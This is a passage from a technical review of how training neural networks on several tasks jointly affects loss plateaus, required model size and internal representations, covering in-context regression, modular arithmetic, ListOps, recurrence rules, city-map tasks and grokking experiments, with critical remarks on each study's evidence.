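| 1 | > 1,000 | > 1,000 | 35.6 | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 26.5 | 60.3 | 13.8 | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The rows for two and three tasks show averages over the combinations that include the task in question. An entry of "> 1,000" means the model was still on the plateau after a million steps.

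Trained together, all six tasks left their plateaus within 3,200 steps on average, far fewer than they take one after another. The single-task times for the four regression tasks add up to 96,200 steps (including 33,800 for sparse linear regression, which the table omits), and the two parity tasks add more than two million. The reduction in examples is larger still. Linear regression needed about 2.3 million sequences on its own and about 20,000 of its own sequences in the six-task mixture. So the joint model does better whether the control matches it in total computation or in examples of the task.

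The size of the speed-up for regression is much less certain than it appears in the table, because the single-task times vary widely within the paper. Linear regression alone left its plateau after 35,600 steps in the main comparison, 19,000 in a second experiment and 2,800 in a third, where a five-task mixture took 2,000. The speed-up therefore ranges from 1.4-fold to 19-fold. Random starts or slightly different settings may explain the variation. The parity result is more certain, since the single-task models failed in both the main comparison and the third experiment.

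When a model trains on pairs of tasks, Sparse Parity(2) averages 26,500 steps across its five possible partners, which include Sparse Parity(3). No pairing can therefore have needed more than about 132,500 steps. Unless the averages leave out failed runs, a model can learn Sparse Parity(2) and Sparse Parity(3) together, even though it can't learn either one alone in a million steps.

Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in two sequence models that aren't transformers, and in a task with real words. In the word task, the model sees lists of four words and must infer from examples which position to copy. When trained on this task alone, the model stayed on a plateau for over 180,000 steps, compared with 3,200 when training also included a version with two-word lists.

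### What happens during a plateau

Kim and colleagues showed that during the loss plateau, the model has already learned to tell which kind of task a sequence contains. At this stage, it gives the best answer possible for that kind of task without using the example pairs to identify the particular function.

For instance, suppose five of the ten values in a Sparse Parity(2) input are −1. Of the 45 possible pairs, 25 contain one value of each sign and multiply to −1, so guessing −1 is right 56% of the time. Over all inputs, guessing the more likely sign for each input is right about 55% of the time, which matches the models' accuracy on the plateau. The models leave the plateau when they start using the examples to find the function.

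*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) examines the same stage in a one-layer transformer trained on a single task. The model receives 16 numbers, copies the first, and then gives the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17 (the remainder after dividing by 17). On the plateau, it got the copied number right but otherwise tended to output the same number repeatedly. Its internal vectors for different sums were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Its attention began shifting gradually towards the right inputs well before the loss fell.

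Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention was the bottleneck by multiplying the attention on the correct inputs by a constant during training. A factor of 10 shortened the plateau, and factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened it. When they gave a new model the attention weights and embeddings from a trained one, the plateau disappeared. Supplying the trained feed-forward weights instead made little difference. For this task, at least, the slow part is learning which inputs to combine. A second task that needs the same attention pattern could plausibly speed this up, but Gopalani and Hu did not train tasks jointly.

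### What the tasks might have in common

Kim and colleagues propose that their tasks share some structure, that this structure is what takes so long to learn, and that training on several tasks together makes it easier to find. To test the first two claims, they trained a model on one task until it left the plateau and then switched it to another. The second task's plateau was shorter than when training started from random weights, so the model had learned something that both tasks use.

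The missing structure is probably not an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came after it. Kim and colleagues built a retrieval task that needs this circuit, trained models on it, and then switched them to the other tasks, but this did not significantly shorten the plateaus. The retrieval task also requires the model to link each item with the value that follows it, so that link probably isn't the missing structure either. Kim and colleagues leave open what the structure is.

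They tested the third claim in a much simpler two-layer network with 15 outputs, all of which depend on the same ten hidden features. The plateau was much shorter when the outputs combined the features in very different ways than when they combined them in similar ways. The number of outputs was the same, so the variety among the tasks shortened the plateau. This supports the general idea, though the network is neither a transformer nor an in-context learner.

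In one exception, joint training helped only one of the two tasks. In Regbench, the model predicts sequences generated by random automata, which are simple machines that move between states and emit symbols. Training on Regbench and quadratic regression together shortened the plateau for quadratic regression but not for Regbench. If the two tasks share a structure, learning that structure can't be the only thing that delays progress on Regbench.

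### A task that needs its parts

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied tasks whose shared structure is known exactly. The input contains 64 bits, of which 16 matter, in four groups of four. In each of the four simple tasks, the network has to say whether one group contains an odd or even number of ones. In the composite task, it has to do the same for all 16 bits together. Extra bits in the input indicate which task to perform.

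The composite task is very hard to learn directly because a network that uses only 15 of the 16 correct bits does no better than guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose the four bits for a simple task. A network that has learned the simple tasks can combine their four answers instead of searching for all 16 bits at once.

When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, but none of the 40 control networks trained on the composite task alone did. The controls processed the same total number of examples, all of them composite, so they saw five times as many examples of that task as the joint networks. They also had five times as many training steps, so neither difference can explain why they failed.

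These are simple feed-forward networks, and Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived". But the experiment is a concrete example of Caruana's idea of eavesdropping, since training on the simple tasks builds features that training on the composite task alone is unlikely to produce. Feature reuse may not fully explain the result, though. Networks with one hidden layer have no later layer to combine the four answers, yet 19 of 40 learned the composite task in joint training, although much more slowly.

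In a related experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two composite tasks that used separate bits, then deleted the neurons that mattered least for the first task. After they had deleted as many as they could without permanently losing the first task, a little retraining often still recovered some of the second, though how much depended heavily on the random initialization. So two tasks can use the same neurons without sharing any useful structure, and such an overlap does not show that one task helped the network learn the other.

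### Learning addition in a smaller model

The benefit can be measured in model size as well as in training steps. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) measures the learning transition, which is the size of the smallest model that learns a task. The team trained models of many sizes, fitted a smooth curve to accuracy against size, and defined the transition as the size at which accuracy reached 80% of its maximum.

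Both and colleagues took their tasks from ListOps, a set of nested calculations such as MAX(3, MIN(7, 4, 9)), whose answer is 4. The models write out the intermediate steps, starting with the innermost operation. Besides maximum (MAX), minimum (MIN) and median (MED), they used addition (ADD), multiplication (PROD), and alternating addition and subtraction (NADD), all modulo some number n. Most of the models apply a single transformer block four times, though ordinary stacked transformers gave similar results.

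MAX and MIN needed the smallest models. ADD and NADD needed models roughly ten times larger, and so did PROD when n was prime. Training ADD alongside an easier task substantially reduced the model size needed to learn it, but training it alongside NADD did not.

The paper gives two figures for how much PROD helps ADD. The first, a factor of 2.5, comes from a comparison at one modulus, probably 20, which most of the main experiments use. The second, 3.6 ± 1.6, summarises results for the non-prime moduli in a range from 10 to 80. At prime moduli the factor was 0.85 ± 0.25, so PROD gave ADD no clear benefit and may have slightly harmed it.

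Joint models in ListOps can also benefit from extra data, but a smaller experiment with three-number calculations kept the total number of examples equal. Both and colleagues trained some models on 900 additions and others on 300 additions, 300 maxima and 300 medians. The mixed models reached 50% accuracy on new additions at a tenth of the size of the addition-only models, which eventually reached about 80%. The mixture therefore lets much smaller models start to learn addition from a third as many examples, although it doesn't match the accuracy of the larger models.

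Some of these runs stopped early if the loss had barely changed for a while, which could have ended training while small models were on a temporary plateau. But when Both and colleagues removed this stopping rule in the three-number experiment and trained for 50,000 steps, models still had to be significantly larger to learn addition alone.

### Why products help with sums

The modulus matters so much because its divisors give a model useful ways to group numbers. With modulus 20, the sum of two even numbers is always even, because subtracting 20 doesn't change whether a number is even. With modulus 43, 42 + 2 becomes 1, so two even numbers can have an odd sum. The same is true of products. A model that separates odd from even numbers can therefore rule out half the answers to any sum or product modulo 20, but this grouping doesn't help modulo 43. Other divisors of the modulus provide similar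 groupings, but a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself.

PROD also makes these groupings easier to discover. Modulo 20, the product is 0 for 72 of the 400 pairs of numbers, whereas each sum occurs exactly 20 times. Both and colleagues suggest that a model can start by learning the common answers and then refine them. ADD and NADD have no common answers to start from, and PROD has almost none when the modulus is prime.

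The models' embeddings, the vectors that represent each number at the input, fit this account. Both and colleagues compared the embeddings of models that had learned their tasks. Models trained on PROD grouped numbers by their remainders when divided by 2 or 3 for modulus 42, and by 3 or 5 for modulus 45. Models trained on ADD and PROD together had the same groups, while models trained on ADD alone had only weak ones. For the prime modulus 43, no model had clear groups. In a separate run with MAX, MED and ADD, odd and even numbers separated before accuracy on addition rose.

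However, the weak structure in the ADD-only models may partly come from the method. Both and colleagues averaged the similarities between numbers over many models before looking for patterns. A network can do modular addition by placing the numbers around a circle, and different networks may place them in different orders. Averaging over such networks would blur a structure that is clear in each one. If so, joint training may do more to lead models to the same structure than to create structure.

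The circle also raises doubts about the paper's explanation for ADD and NADD, that the two tasks need incompatible representations. In principle, one circle can serve both tasks, since addition moves around it in one direction and subtraction in the other. A simpler explanation is that neither task is easy for the model to learn first.

### Shuffling the addition table

If MAX and MED help with addition by teaching the model about numbers, they should not help with a task where the numbers mean nothing. To test this, Both and colleagues randomly rearranged the answers in the addition table modulo 26, keeping only the rule that A + B equals B + A. Learning this table means memorising 351 unrelated entries.

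Learning the shuffled table alone required a model nearly as large as learning real addition alone. This suggests that models trained only on addition, at sizes near the transition, gain little from the regularity of arithmetic and may memorise the table instead. Training on MAX and MED as well made real addition much easier to learn, but made shuffled addition harder.

How much harder is unclear, because the paper gives two different accuracies. The figure captions put the mixed model at about 20% on shuffled addition, while the main text says 60% without stating the condition. The captions also say the mixed model never exceeded 80% across all three tasks. If each task made up a third of the test and the model answered MAX and MED perfectly, 20% on shuffled addition would give 73% overall, and 60% would give 87%. The 20% figure fits the 80% limit better, but this check is rough because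 one calculation can contain several operations.

The test supports the claim that the benefit depends on the meaning of the numbers. It reverses Caruana's shuffle test, which scrambles the helper task and leaves the main one intact. Also running Caruana's version, with real addition and scrambled PROD answers, would show whether the model needs PROD's actual content or just benefits from having a second task.

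### Too small, or stuck?

A model below the learning transition might have too few weights to do addition, or it might have enough weights but fail to find a solution in training. Transfer experiments by Both and colleagues help decide between these explanations. They trained a model that was too small to learn addition from scratch on MAX and MED, then gradually replaced those tasks with addition. The model learned addition almost immediately. It forgot MAX and MED as they disappeared from the training data, but its embeddings kept their structure. This worked in models as small as a seventh of the size normally needed to learn addition.

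So the small models do have enough weights for addition, and they usually fail because training doesn't find the solution. A learning transition is therefore the smallest size at which training succeeds from a given starting point, which can be far above the smallest size at which a model can do the task.

In a second version, the model trained on ADD and PROD together, then on ADD alone. It reached over 95% accuracy, while a model trained only on ADD stayed near 15%. The MAX and MED version is better evidence of transfer, because its first stage included no addition. Both and colleagues conclude that the structured embeddings cause the improvement, but the attention and feed-forward weights carry over too. Copying only the embeddings into a new model would test the claim more directly.

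### A second rule that hurts, then helps

So far the amount of training on the second task has been more or less fixed. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, varied it and found that a little of a second task can be worse than none. Their transformers continue number sequences in which each number depends on the previous two:

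qₜ = a₁qₜ₋₁ + a₂qₜ₋₂ (mod 127)

The pair (a₁, a₂) is the rule. Starting from 1 and 2, the rule (1, 1) gives 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. The rule (2, 3) gives 7, 20, 61 and then 55, since 182 − 127 = 55. In the main version, each sequence follows one rule throughout, and the model has to work out the rule from the numbers.

Each rule has 127², or 16,129, possible pairs of starting numbers. Chen and colleagues trained two-layer models on different fractions of these pairs for two rules, here called A and B, and tested them on held-out pairs.

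| Share of rule A's examples | Share of rule B's examples | Result on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30% | B succeeds |
| 5% | 30% | B fails |
| 30% | none | A fails |
| 30% | 50% | A succeeds |

Adding about 800 examples of rule A stopped the model from learning rule B, which it had learned from the same data without them. But when the model had a large amount of data for B, it could learn A from fewer examples than it needed when trained on A alone. Chen and colleagues describe this as competition at small amounts and support at large ones, but do not test a mechanism. The model may memorise a few hundred sequences from the other rule as exceptions, which interferes with learning the general rule. With thousands of these sequences, learning the second rule may become easier than memorising them, and both rules could use the same machinery for arithmetic modulo 127.

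Each result in the table comes from one random start, so the results need repeating. But Chen and colleagues used four starts for a series that fixed rule (1, 1) at 30% and varied the amount of data for (2, 3). The effect again reversed as that amount increased.

Some of the benefit in the positive result might come from extra training updates. Chen and colleagues counted training in passes through the data, and each pass has more updates when there is more data. A model with 30% of A and 50% of B can therefore get up to 2.7 times as many updates as one with 30% of A alone. The harmful case doesn't have this problem, because adding 5% of A's examples also gave the model more updates and it still did worse.

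### Adding rules one at a time

The order of training matters too. A two-layer model trained jointly from the start learned two rules, and deeper or wider models learned three. The paper is inconsistent about four rules. One passage and an appendix report that no model learned all four, even with 12 layers or four times the usual width, and that the models fitted their training data but stayed near chance on new sequences. A later passage says joint training works for "at most 4 rules".

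Models got further with a curriculum, in which training starts easy and gets harder. Chen and colleagues began with two rules and added another whenever test accuracy reached 95%, keeping the earlier rules in the data. Two-layer models learned five rules this way, and four-layer models learned ten. In a harder version with two rules and 10% of the numbers hidden, a model trained jointly failed to learn the task within 1,200 passes through the data. A model reached over 98% accuracy if it first learned one rule with hidden numbers and then added the other, or if it learned both rules before any numbers were hidden. Each change lowered accuracy at first, so a short test straight after adding the second rule would have wrongly suggested lasting negative transfer.

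As in the transfer experiments with addition, the final model was capable of the task all along, but joint training from random weights didn't find the solution.

Chen and colleagues also used linear probes to predict, from the models' activations, which of two rules a sequence followed. In two-layer models, a probe on the second layer's feed-forward activations was right about 98% of the time. In one-layer models, the same kind of probe was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Yet a one-layer model given 200 random openings, each followed by a few numbers from one rule, continued that rule correctly at least 99.5% of the time for both rules. A network can therefore learn two tasks jointly and behave differently for each, even when a linear probe at the tested sites can't identify which task it is doing.

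### What decides between help and harm

Similarity between tasks is a poor guide to whether they help each other. NADD looks much more like addition than MAX does, but MAX is the better partner. A helper task seems to need some part that the model can learn easily and that the harder task can use. Further support from outside arithmetic comes from Both and colleagues, whose models learned to combine rearrangements of two groups of three objects, with or without extra tasks that dealt with one group at a time. The extra tasks let smaller models learn, though how much smaller is uncertain. The text gives a five- to six-fold reduction, but one figure shows 1,100 weights against 1,900, a factor of only 1.7.

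The two parity tasks in Kim and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern badly. The model couldn't learn either task alone within a million steps, so neither could give it an easy start as MAX does. Kim and colleagues suggest that each task may give the model a slightly different view of the same missing structure. If so, it is still unclear why ADD and NADD don't help each other in the same way. Answer frequencies don't explain the difference, since they give a model little to start from in either pair.

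Interference also seems to depend on how easily the model can tell the tasks apart. When Chen and colleagues put a tag before each number marking which rule applied, the two-layer model learned ten rules jointly instead of two. The tagged and untagged sequences were also built differently, so the tag may not account for the whole gap. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the models could already distinguish the kinds of task during the plateau, which may be one reason mixing them did so little harm.

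Results for pairs of tasks don't reliably predict what happens in larger mixtures. At prime moduli, training on MAX alongside PROD made PROD learnable in models about 3.3 times smaller. When Both and colleagues added ADD as a third task, PROD needed a model about 1.3 times larger than it did alone.

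## How the mix of training tasks changes internal representations

Most of the experiments so far compared how fast networks learn or how large they have to be, so they provide less evidence about what joint training does to their internal representations. A network may use the same internal parts for several tasks. Whether those parts differ from what any one of the tasks would have produced alone is a separate question.

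In *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, Li and McClelland (2022) found that tasks shared components in small transformers trained to rearrange lists of coloured and textured shapes. The six tasks were copying a list, reversing it, grouping its items by shape or by colour, and sorting them by two different orders of priority. A two-layer model with one attention head per layer could learn to sort, but it couldn't learn all six tasks together. (Attention heads are attention operations that run in parallel within a layer, and are unrelated to output heads.) Models with more attention heads could learn all six. When Li and McClelland switched off single attention heads in one of these models, accuracy usually fell on several tasks, so the model did not have a separate head for each task. It also learned similar vectors for the names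 of similar tasks, such as the two sorting tasks.

To find out whether joint training changes a representation, researchers also have to compare the joint model with models trained on each task alone. The most thorough such comparison uses geometry.

### Seven tasks about the same cities

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers to answer questions about 5,075 real cities. Each city has a random identifier of up to four digits, and the model never receives coordinates. A typical training example, `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`, gives the distance between two cities on a flat map, in tenths of a degree. The model reads each example one character at a time. It has to learn from many such examples where each city lies, or at least enough about it to predict the next answer.

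The table lists the seven tasks, with the shape that the cities form inside a model trained on that task alone.

| Task | Answer | Shape of the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are | Thin threads |
| Triangle area | Area of the triangle between three cities | Arcs |
| Angle | Angle formed by three cities | A flat sheet |
| Compass | Direction from one city to another, out of eight | Separate clusters |
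| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of several others | A diffuse cloud |
| Perimeter | Length of the outline around several cities | A flat sheet |
| Crossing | Whether two lines between cities cross | The model fails to learn the task |

These shapes come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most. Park took each city's activations from layer 5 of the six-layer model and plotted them along the top few directions. The shapes varied between random starts, but the differences between tasks remained visible. The arrangement of the cities hardly changed after the first 15% of training, although accuracy kept improving.

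A linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from all six models that had learned their task, even though the models' PCA plots look nothing alike. They would seem much the same from the probe results alone, because the probe uses only the directions that encode the coordinates.

### Models with no task in common become more alike

Park compared the models using CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score in layer 5 was as low as 0.48 between single-task models, but every score between models trained on two tasks exceeded 0.84.

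Some of those two-task models shared a task, which could explain part of the similarity. Park therefore averaged the scores of models with no task in common, for example one trained on distance and angle and another on compass and perimeter. In layers 4 to 6, the average rose between one task and two, then stayed near 0.85 with three. In layer 3, it was still rising at three tasks. Models trained on the same two tasks from different random starts scored at least 0.89, so 0.85 is close to the most we could expect from models with different tasks. Park left the crossing task out of the averages because the model trained on it alone had learned nothing.

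Park considers this partial support for the hypothesis that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. The single-task models were accurate on their own tasks, so undertraining alone doesn't explain the result. Every model trained on 42 million examples in total, which rules out longer training as the cause.

The single-task and two-task models didn't train on the same number of distinct examples, though. Each task had one million, so a single-task model trained on its million examples 42 times, while a two-task model trained on two million 21 times. More varied data might make representations more regular even without a second task. Training a single-task model on two million distinct examples would test this.

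Chance similarity is less of a concern. With 256 activation values per city and about 4,500 cities after Park's exclusions, the approximate formula from Murphy and colleagues gives a similarity of only about 0.05 for random data.

### What the rise in CKA may consist of

In the model trained on all seven tasks, the main PCA directions form a recognisable map of the world, although neither the training nor the PCA used coordinates. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, an abstract that describes the same set-up, reports that linear maps of the world exist in all the models and that joint training amplifies them until they dominate the principal components.

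This matters for interpreting the CKA result, because CKA depends mainly on the directions with the most variance. Suppose two networks each represent the cities with four uncorrelated directions. Two encode the map, which is the same in both networks, and the other two encode something unrelated between the networks. If all four directions have the same variance, CKA is 0.5. If the variance of each map direction grows by a factor of 2.4 in both networks, CKA rises to 2.4² / (2.4² + 1²), or about 0.85, even though neither network has gained any information about the cities and the unrelated directions are still there.

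We can't tell from Park's numbers how much of the real increase comes from amplification. Computing CKA after removing the map directions from each model would help. If what remains also became more alike with more tasks, amplification of the map would not explain all of the convergence.

The set-up also makes convergence easy because every answer depends only on the coordinates, so one map can serve all seven tasks. Tasks that depend on unrelated facts would not share a solution like this.

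### A task that needs a partner

The crossing task is a clear case of cross-task emergence. A model trained on crossing alone stayed near chance accuracy, and a probe couldn't recover the cities' coordinates. Models learned crossing when it was paired with any one of the other six tasks. These models were trained on only about half as many crossing examples, drawn from the same pool of one million, so neither the amount nor the variety of crossing data can explain the difference.

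The lack of detail in a true-or-false answer can't be the whole problem either, because the inside task has the same kind of answer and the model learns it alone. Park suggests that the model builds a map while learning the partner task, then uses it for crossing. That would resemble the composite task of Michaud and colleagues, where simple tasks supplied the parts of a harder one. This is plausible, but Park did not test it. A simple test would be to train a model on angles until the map appears, then switch entirely to crossing. If the missing map was the problem, the model should now learn crossing without a partner task.

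A longer single-task run might still have succeeded. The crossing model got past one plateau, probably by learning the format of the answers, before it got stuck on another.

### Adding cities that do not exist

The second half of Park's work tests whether a model with a good map can add new cities to it. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task model on examples that mention them. If all seven tasks use the same map, the model should be able to learn where an Atlantis city is from angle questions and then answer compass questions about it.

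Each fine-tuning set had 100,000 examples of a single task, each including an Atlantis city. Park mixed in 20,000 of the original examples to prevent forgetting, and a few hundred ordinary examples of each task. The score for each task runs from 0, for no improvement on Atlantis, to 1, for performance as good as on ordinary cities. The scale is logarithmic for numerical answers, so if the error on Atlantis starts at 1,000 and the error on ordinary cities is 10, reducing the Atlantis error to 100 gives a score of 0.5.

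Fine-tuning on angles improved the answers about Atlantis on all the tasks, but fine-tuning on distances improved only distances. Transfer between two tasks tended to be greater when their *single-task* models had similar representations. This is odd, because those models were separate from the network being fine-tuned, which had learned all seven tasks together. But Park calls the relationship weak, and distance may account for part of it. Excluding crossing, in five of the 30 pairings of a fine-tuning task with a different test task, the fine-tuning task is distance, and these five combine low CKA with no transfer.

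To study combinations, Park needed an expectation of what two tasks should achieve together, and proposed a "best-teacher" rule:

Impᵢ(Dⱼ ∪ Dₖ) = max(Impᵢ(Dⱼ), Impᵢ(Dₖ))

Here Dⱼ and Dₖ are the fine-tuning sets for tasks j and k, and Impᵢ is the improvement on task i. Suppose fine-tuning on angle data alone gives a score of 0.8 on compass questions about Atlantis, and fine-tuning on distance data alone gives 0.1. The rule predicts 0.8 for fine-tuning on both, because the model still trains on all the angle data and nothing in the distance data contradicts it.

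Park fine-tuned the model on all 21 pairs of tasks and averaged the results of four runs. The pairs that consistently fell short of the rule all included distance. Models trained on these pairs did worse than a model trained only on the better of the two tasks. In the made-up example, also training on correct distances to the same cities might lower the compass score from 0.8 to 0.5.

The activations show a similar split. Park trained a linear probe to predict coordinates from the activations for 4,000 ordinary cities, then applied it to the Atlantis cities. The probe's errors were nearly ten times larger after fine-tuning on task pairs that included distance than after fine-tuning on other pairs. In a model fine-tuned on angle and compass, the Atlantis cities lay within the map and roughly in the right place, while in one fine-tuned on distance and perimeter they lay outside it.

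Two further experiments narrow down the cause. A model with about four times as many parameters had the same problem with distance, so a simple lack of capacity is unlikely to be the cause. When Park included Atlantis from the start of training, the model placed its cities as accurately as any others, so their position in the ocean is not inherently difficult to learn.

Park concludes from the second experiment that the failure comes from fine-tuning. That is probably right, but the comparison also changed the number of tasks. The model trained on Atlantis from the start learned about it through all seven tasks, while the fine-tuned models that failed learned about it through only two. Fine-tuning on all seven would show whether the other tasks can outweigh the distance task.

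Park calls distance a divergent task, meaning that a model trained on it alone has representations unlike those of the other single-task models. With only one such task, we can't tell whether divergence is what predicts the harm, since distance may be unusual in some other way. Park accordingly describes the evidence as correlational, and doesn't claim that making a task's representation more typical would fix the problem. It also isn't obvious from a task itself whether it will be divergent. Perimeter wasn't, even though a perimeter is a sum of distances.

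### Sharing when answering and sharing when learning

Park's explanation depends on the difference between the forward pass, which computes the network's answer, and the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights during training. Several tasks can use the same representation in the forward pass even if the backward pass doesn't change that representation for all of them.

For example, suppose the seven-task model stores each city's position in a few map directions, and the distance calculation also uses some directions that the other tasks don't. These extra directions make no difference for Paris or Lima, because the map directions already hold the right position. For a new city, training could either move the city to the right place on the map or change its values in the extra directions so that the distances come out right. Training makes whichever change reduces the error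 fastest. If that is the change to the extra directions, distance answers improve but answers on the other tasks do not.

This account fits the off-map positions of the Atlantis cities, but Park didn't identify the extra directions. The account also doesn't fully explain why distance data interferes with angle data, which would have put the cities on the map if used alone. Perhaps training on the distance data reduces much of the early error by moving the cities elsewhere, and the model then learns the angle data with the cities in their new positions.

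A simpler possibility is that the distance task never relied much on the shared map, even for ordinary cities. PCA, probes and CKA show that the map exists but not which tasks use it, which an intervention could show. If all seven tasks use the map, shifting a city's activations along the map directions, for instance from Paris to Lima, should change the answers to all of them to match. If the distance answers didn't change, the problem would lie in the forward pass as well.

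Park's models are small, share one architecture, and learned from synthetic data about a world with just two coordinates. It is unknown whether large models trained on ordinary text have divergent tasks.

### Several kinds of arithmetic in one network

In a group of preprints, Xu studies the weights of joint models as well as their activations. For *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained two-layer transformers on pairs of numbers from 0 to 96. One shared network fed separate output heads for a + b, a × b and, in some runs, a² + b², all modulo 97. Xu used half of the possible pairs for training and half for testing. On tasks like these, networks often memorise the training pairs and only much later start getting new pairs right, which is known as grokking.

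Xu reports that the tasks generalise in a consistent order, with multiplication first, then the sum of squares, then addition, but the preprint's tables support only part of this. Multiplication was first or tied for first in 14 of the 15 three-task runs, but the full order held in only six, including all three with the strongest weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step). In two-task runs, multiplication's average lead over addition was at most 200 steps out of 13,000 to 45,000, and addition was ahead with the weakest weight decay.

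The more interesting result, which gets less attention in the preprint, is that joint training made learning slower. With the strongest weight decay, a network trained on addition alone generalised after 2,500 to 3,100 steps, and one trained on multiplication alone took 2,600 to 3,000. A network trained on both took 9,700 to 16,100 steps, and one trained on all three tasks took 12,300 to 30,500 to generalise on each. Every pair of numbers came with the answers for all the tasks, so the slowdown wasn't caused by having fewer addition examples in each step.

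Kim and colleagues found the opposite with in-context learning, where extra tasks shortened the plateau. One likely reason is that none of Xu's tasks was hard to learn alone, so adding another task could help little. The choice of 97 as the modulus may matter too, since multiplication didn't clearly help addition at prime moduli in Both and colleagues' experiments.

### Few directions, but fragile

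Xu also asked how much of the weight space the network uses during training. Xu saved the weights at many points during training, subtracted the starting weights, and applied PCA to the differences to find the main directions along which the weights moved. Xu then rebuilt the final network from only the first few directions.

The networks have over 300,000 weights, but between three and ten directions were enough for every task to exceed 90% accuracy. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, repeated the test with three model sizes and five levels of weight decay. (The date is probably a misprint, since the preprint cites papers from 2026.) Five directions gave an average accuracy of 93% to 99% in all 15 combinations. These directions cover only the shared transformer layers. The output heads and the embeddings, which often hold much of the structure in modular arithmetic, kept their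 fully trained values.

Each of these few directions is a change to every weight in the network, so a network built from five of them isn't simple in any ordinary sense. PCA also fitted the directions to a set of points that included the final weights, which makes a good reconstruction less surprising. Without the same numbers for single-task networks, we can't say whether joint training affected the number of directions.

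The preprints also describe the solutions as abruptly all-or-nothing, and here again the tables are more moderate than the text:

- Xu writes that accuracy is near chance until the last necessary direction is included. In a three-task run that needed five directions, three already gave 74% to 95%, where chance is about 1%.
- Xu writes that simplifying each weight matrix separately, by keeping only its 64 strongest components, reduces accuracy to chance. The results table has values from 3% to 87%, with the highest at low weight decay.

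More dramatic evidence of fragility comes from scaling the total weight change up or down by 5%, which reportedly reduced accuracy to chance. This is hard to reconcile with the reconstructions. In one three-task run, five directions covered 99.3% of the squared movement during training, and accuracy stayed above 96% when the weight change was reconstructed from them. If that share also holds for the final weights, the reconstruction left out a part about 8% as long as the whole change, a larger edit than the 5% scaling. The direction of an edit may matter more than its size, but the scaling result is surprising enough that it needs repeating.

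In another test, Xu deleted a fraction of the part of each training update that lay outside the main directions. Deleting 1% delayed generalisation by about 29% in a two-task network. With 10%, 15% or 25% deleted, the network did not generalise within 50,000 steps, but with 50% deleted it did. Xu suggests that the larger deletion forces training onto an alternative route. I would want to rule out noise first, since the whole series used one random start. In another of Xu's experiments with that same start, what appears to be the same 25% deletion only delayed learning, from 13,900 steps to 23,700.

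### Whether the tasks reuse each other's parts

In the second preprint, Xu claims that the tasks are separate in the network's activations but mixed in its weights. To show this, Xu removed the ten directions that mattered most to one task's loss. Removing addition's directions lowered accuracy by 10 to 35 percentage points on addition and by less than one point on the other tasks.

However, the preprint describes the method as removing these directions from the weights. If so, the result is evidence that the tasks are partly separable in the weights, at least along well-chosen directions. The result may also be partly trivial, because each task has its own output head and damage to that head can't affect the others. Xu gives a selectivity score, where 1 means that only the intended task suffers. The score was above 0.96 overall but 0.65 to 0.88 inside the shared layers, where average damage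 to the other tasks was about 6% to 21% of the damage to the intended one. The tasks therefore seem largely distinct inside the shared layers, with some overlap.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) looks for reuse more directly. The sum of squares can be written as (a + b)² − 2ab, so a network that can already add and multiply might build on both. Xu nudged the attention weights along the main directions of training and measured which inputs this affected most. In an addition network, the effect rose and fell as a + b increased, most strongly at a frequency of 26 cycles. That frequency accounted for 9% of the pattern in a network trained only on a² + b², and 20% with joint training. If all frequencies were equally strong, each would account for about 2%.

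This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the sum of squares reuses addition's wave. The tasks share attention weights and activations, so the main directions of training in the joint network include the changes that addition itself requires. A small change along those directions could produce the wave even if the sum of squares made no use of it. To show reuse, Xu would have to remove the wave from the activations and check whether answers to a² + b² get worse. Xu acknowledges that the decomposition is far from exact and makes no claim beyond modular arithmetic. Xu also proposes training the sum of squares with only addition or only multiplication, to find out what each contributes.

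No independent replication of these multi-task results was known as of October 2026. The three preprints share an author and at least some of the same training runs, so they don't count as three separate confirmations. In Xu's analysis, multiplication also produces a wave, but only after each number is replaced with its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed number must be raised to give it. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms, so multiplication becomes a kind of addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) provides some outside support for this account by describing a transformer trained only on multiplication modulo 113 in similar terms, but it isn't evidence about what happens when a network learns addition at the same time.

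*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses a design that would suit a replication. It trains one transformer body on modular arithmetic in two "languages" that share no tokens, so the two tasks are known to have the same solution. In Xu's experiments, nobody knows in advance how much addition and multiplication should share, so it is hard to say whether a given overlap is large or small.

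## How many training tasks it takes to solve tasks never trained on

Most of the experiments so far tested networks on new examples of the tasks they had trained on. A transformer trained on enough related tasks can also solve tasks from the same family that it never trained on. The number of tasks needed depends on the network, how long it trains and how varied the tasks are.

### Two ways to predict the next value

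The standard test is in-context linear regression, one of the tasks that Kim and colleagues mixed to shorten plateaus. The input is again a series of pairs (x, y), but y is now a weighted sum of the numbers in x, plus some noise. Kim and colleagues counted all of linear regression as one task, but here each list of hidden weights, or weight vector w, is a separate task, and linear regression is the family of tasks.

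Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, compared transformers with two reference predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the pairs come from one of the training tasks. It averages the training tasks' weights, giving more influence to the tasks that fit the pairs better:

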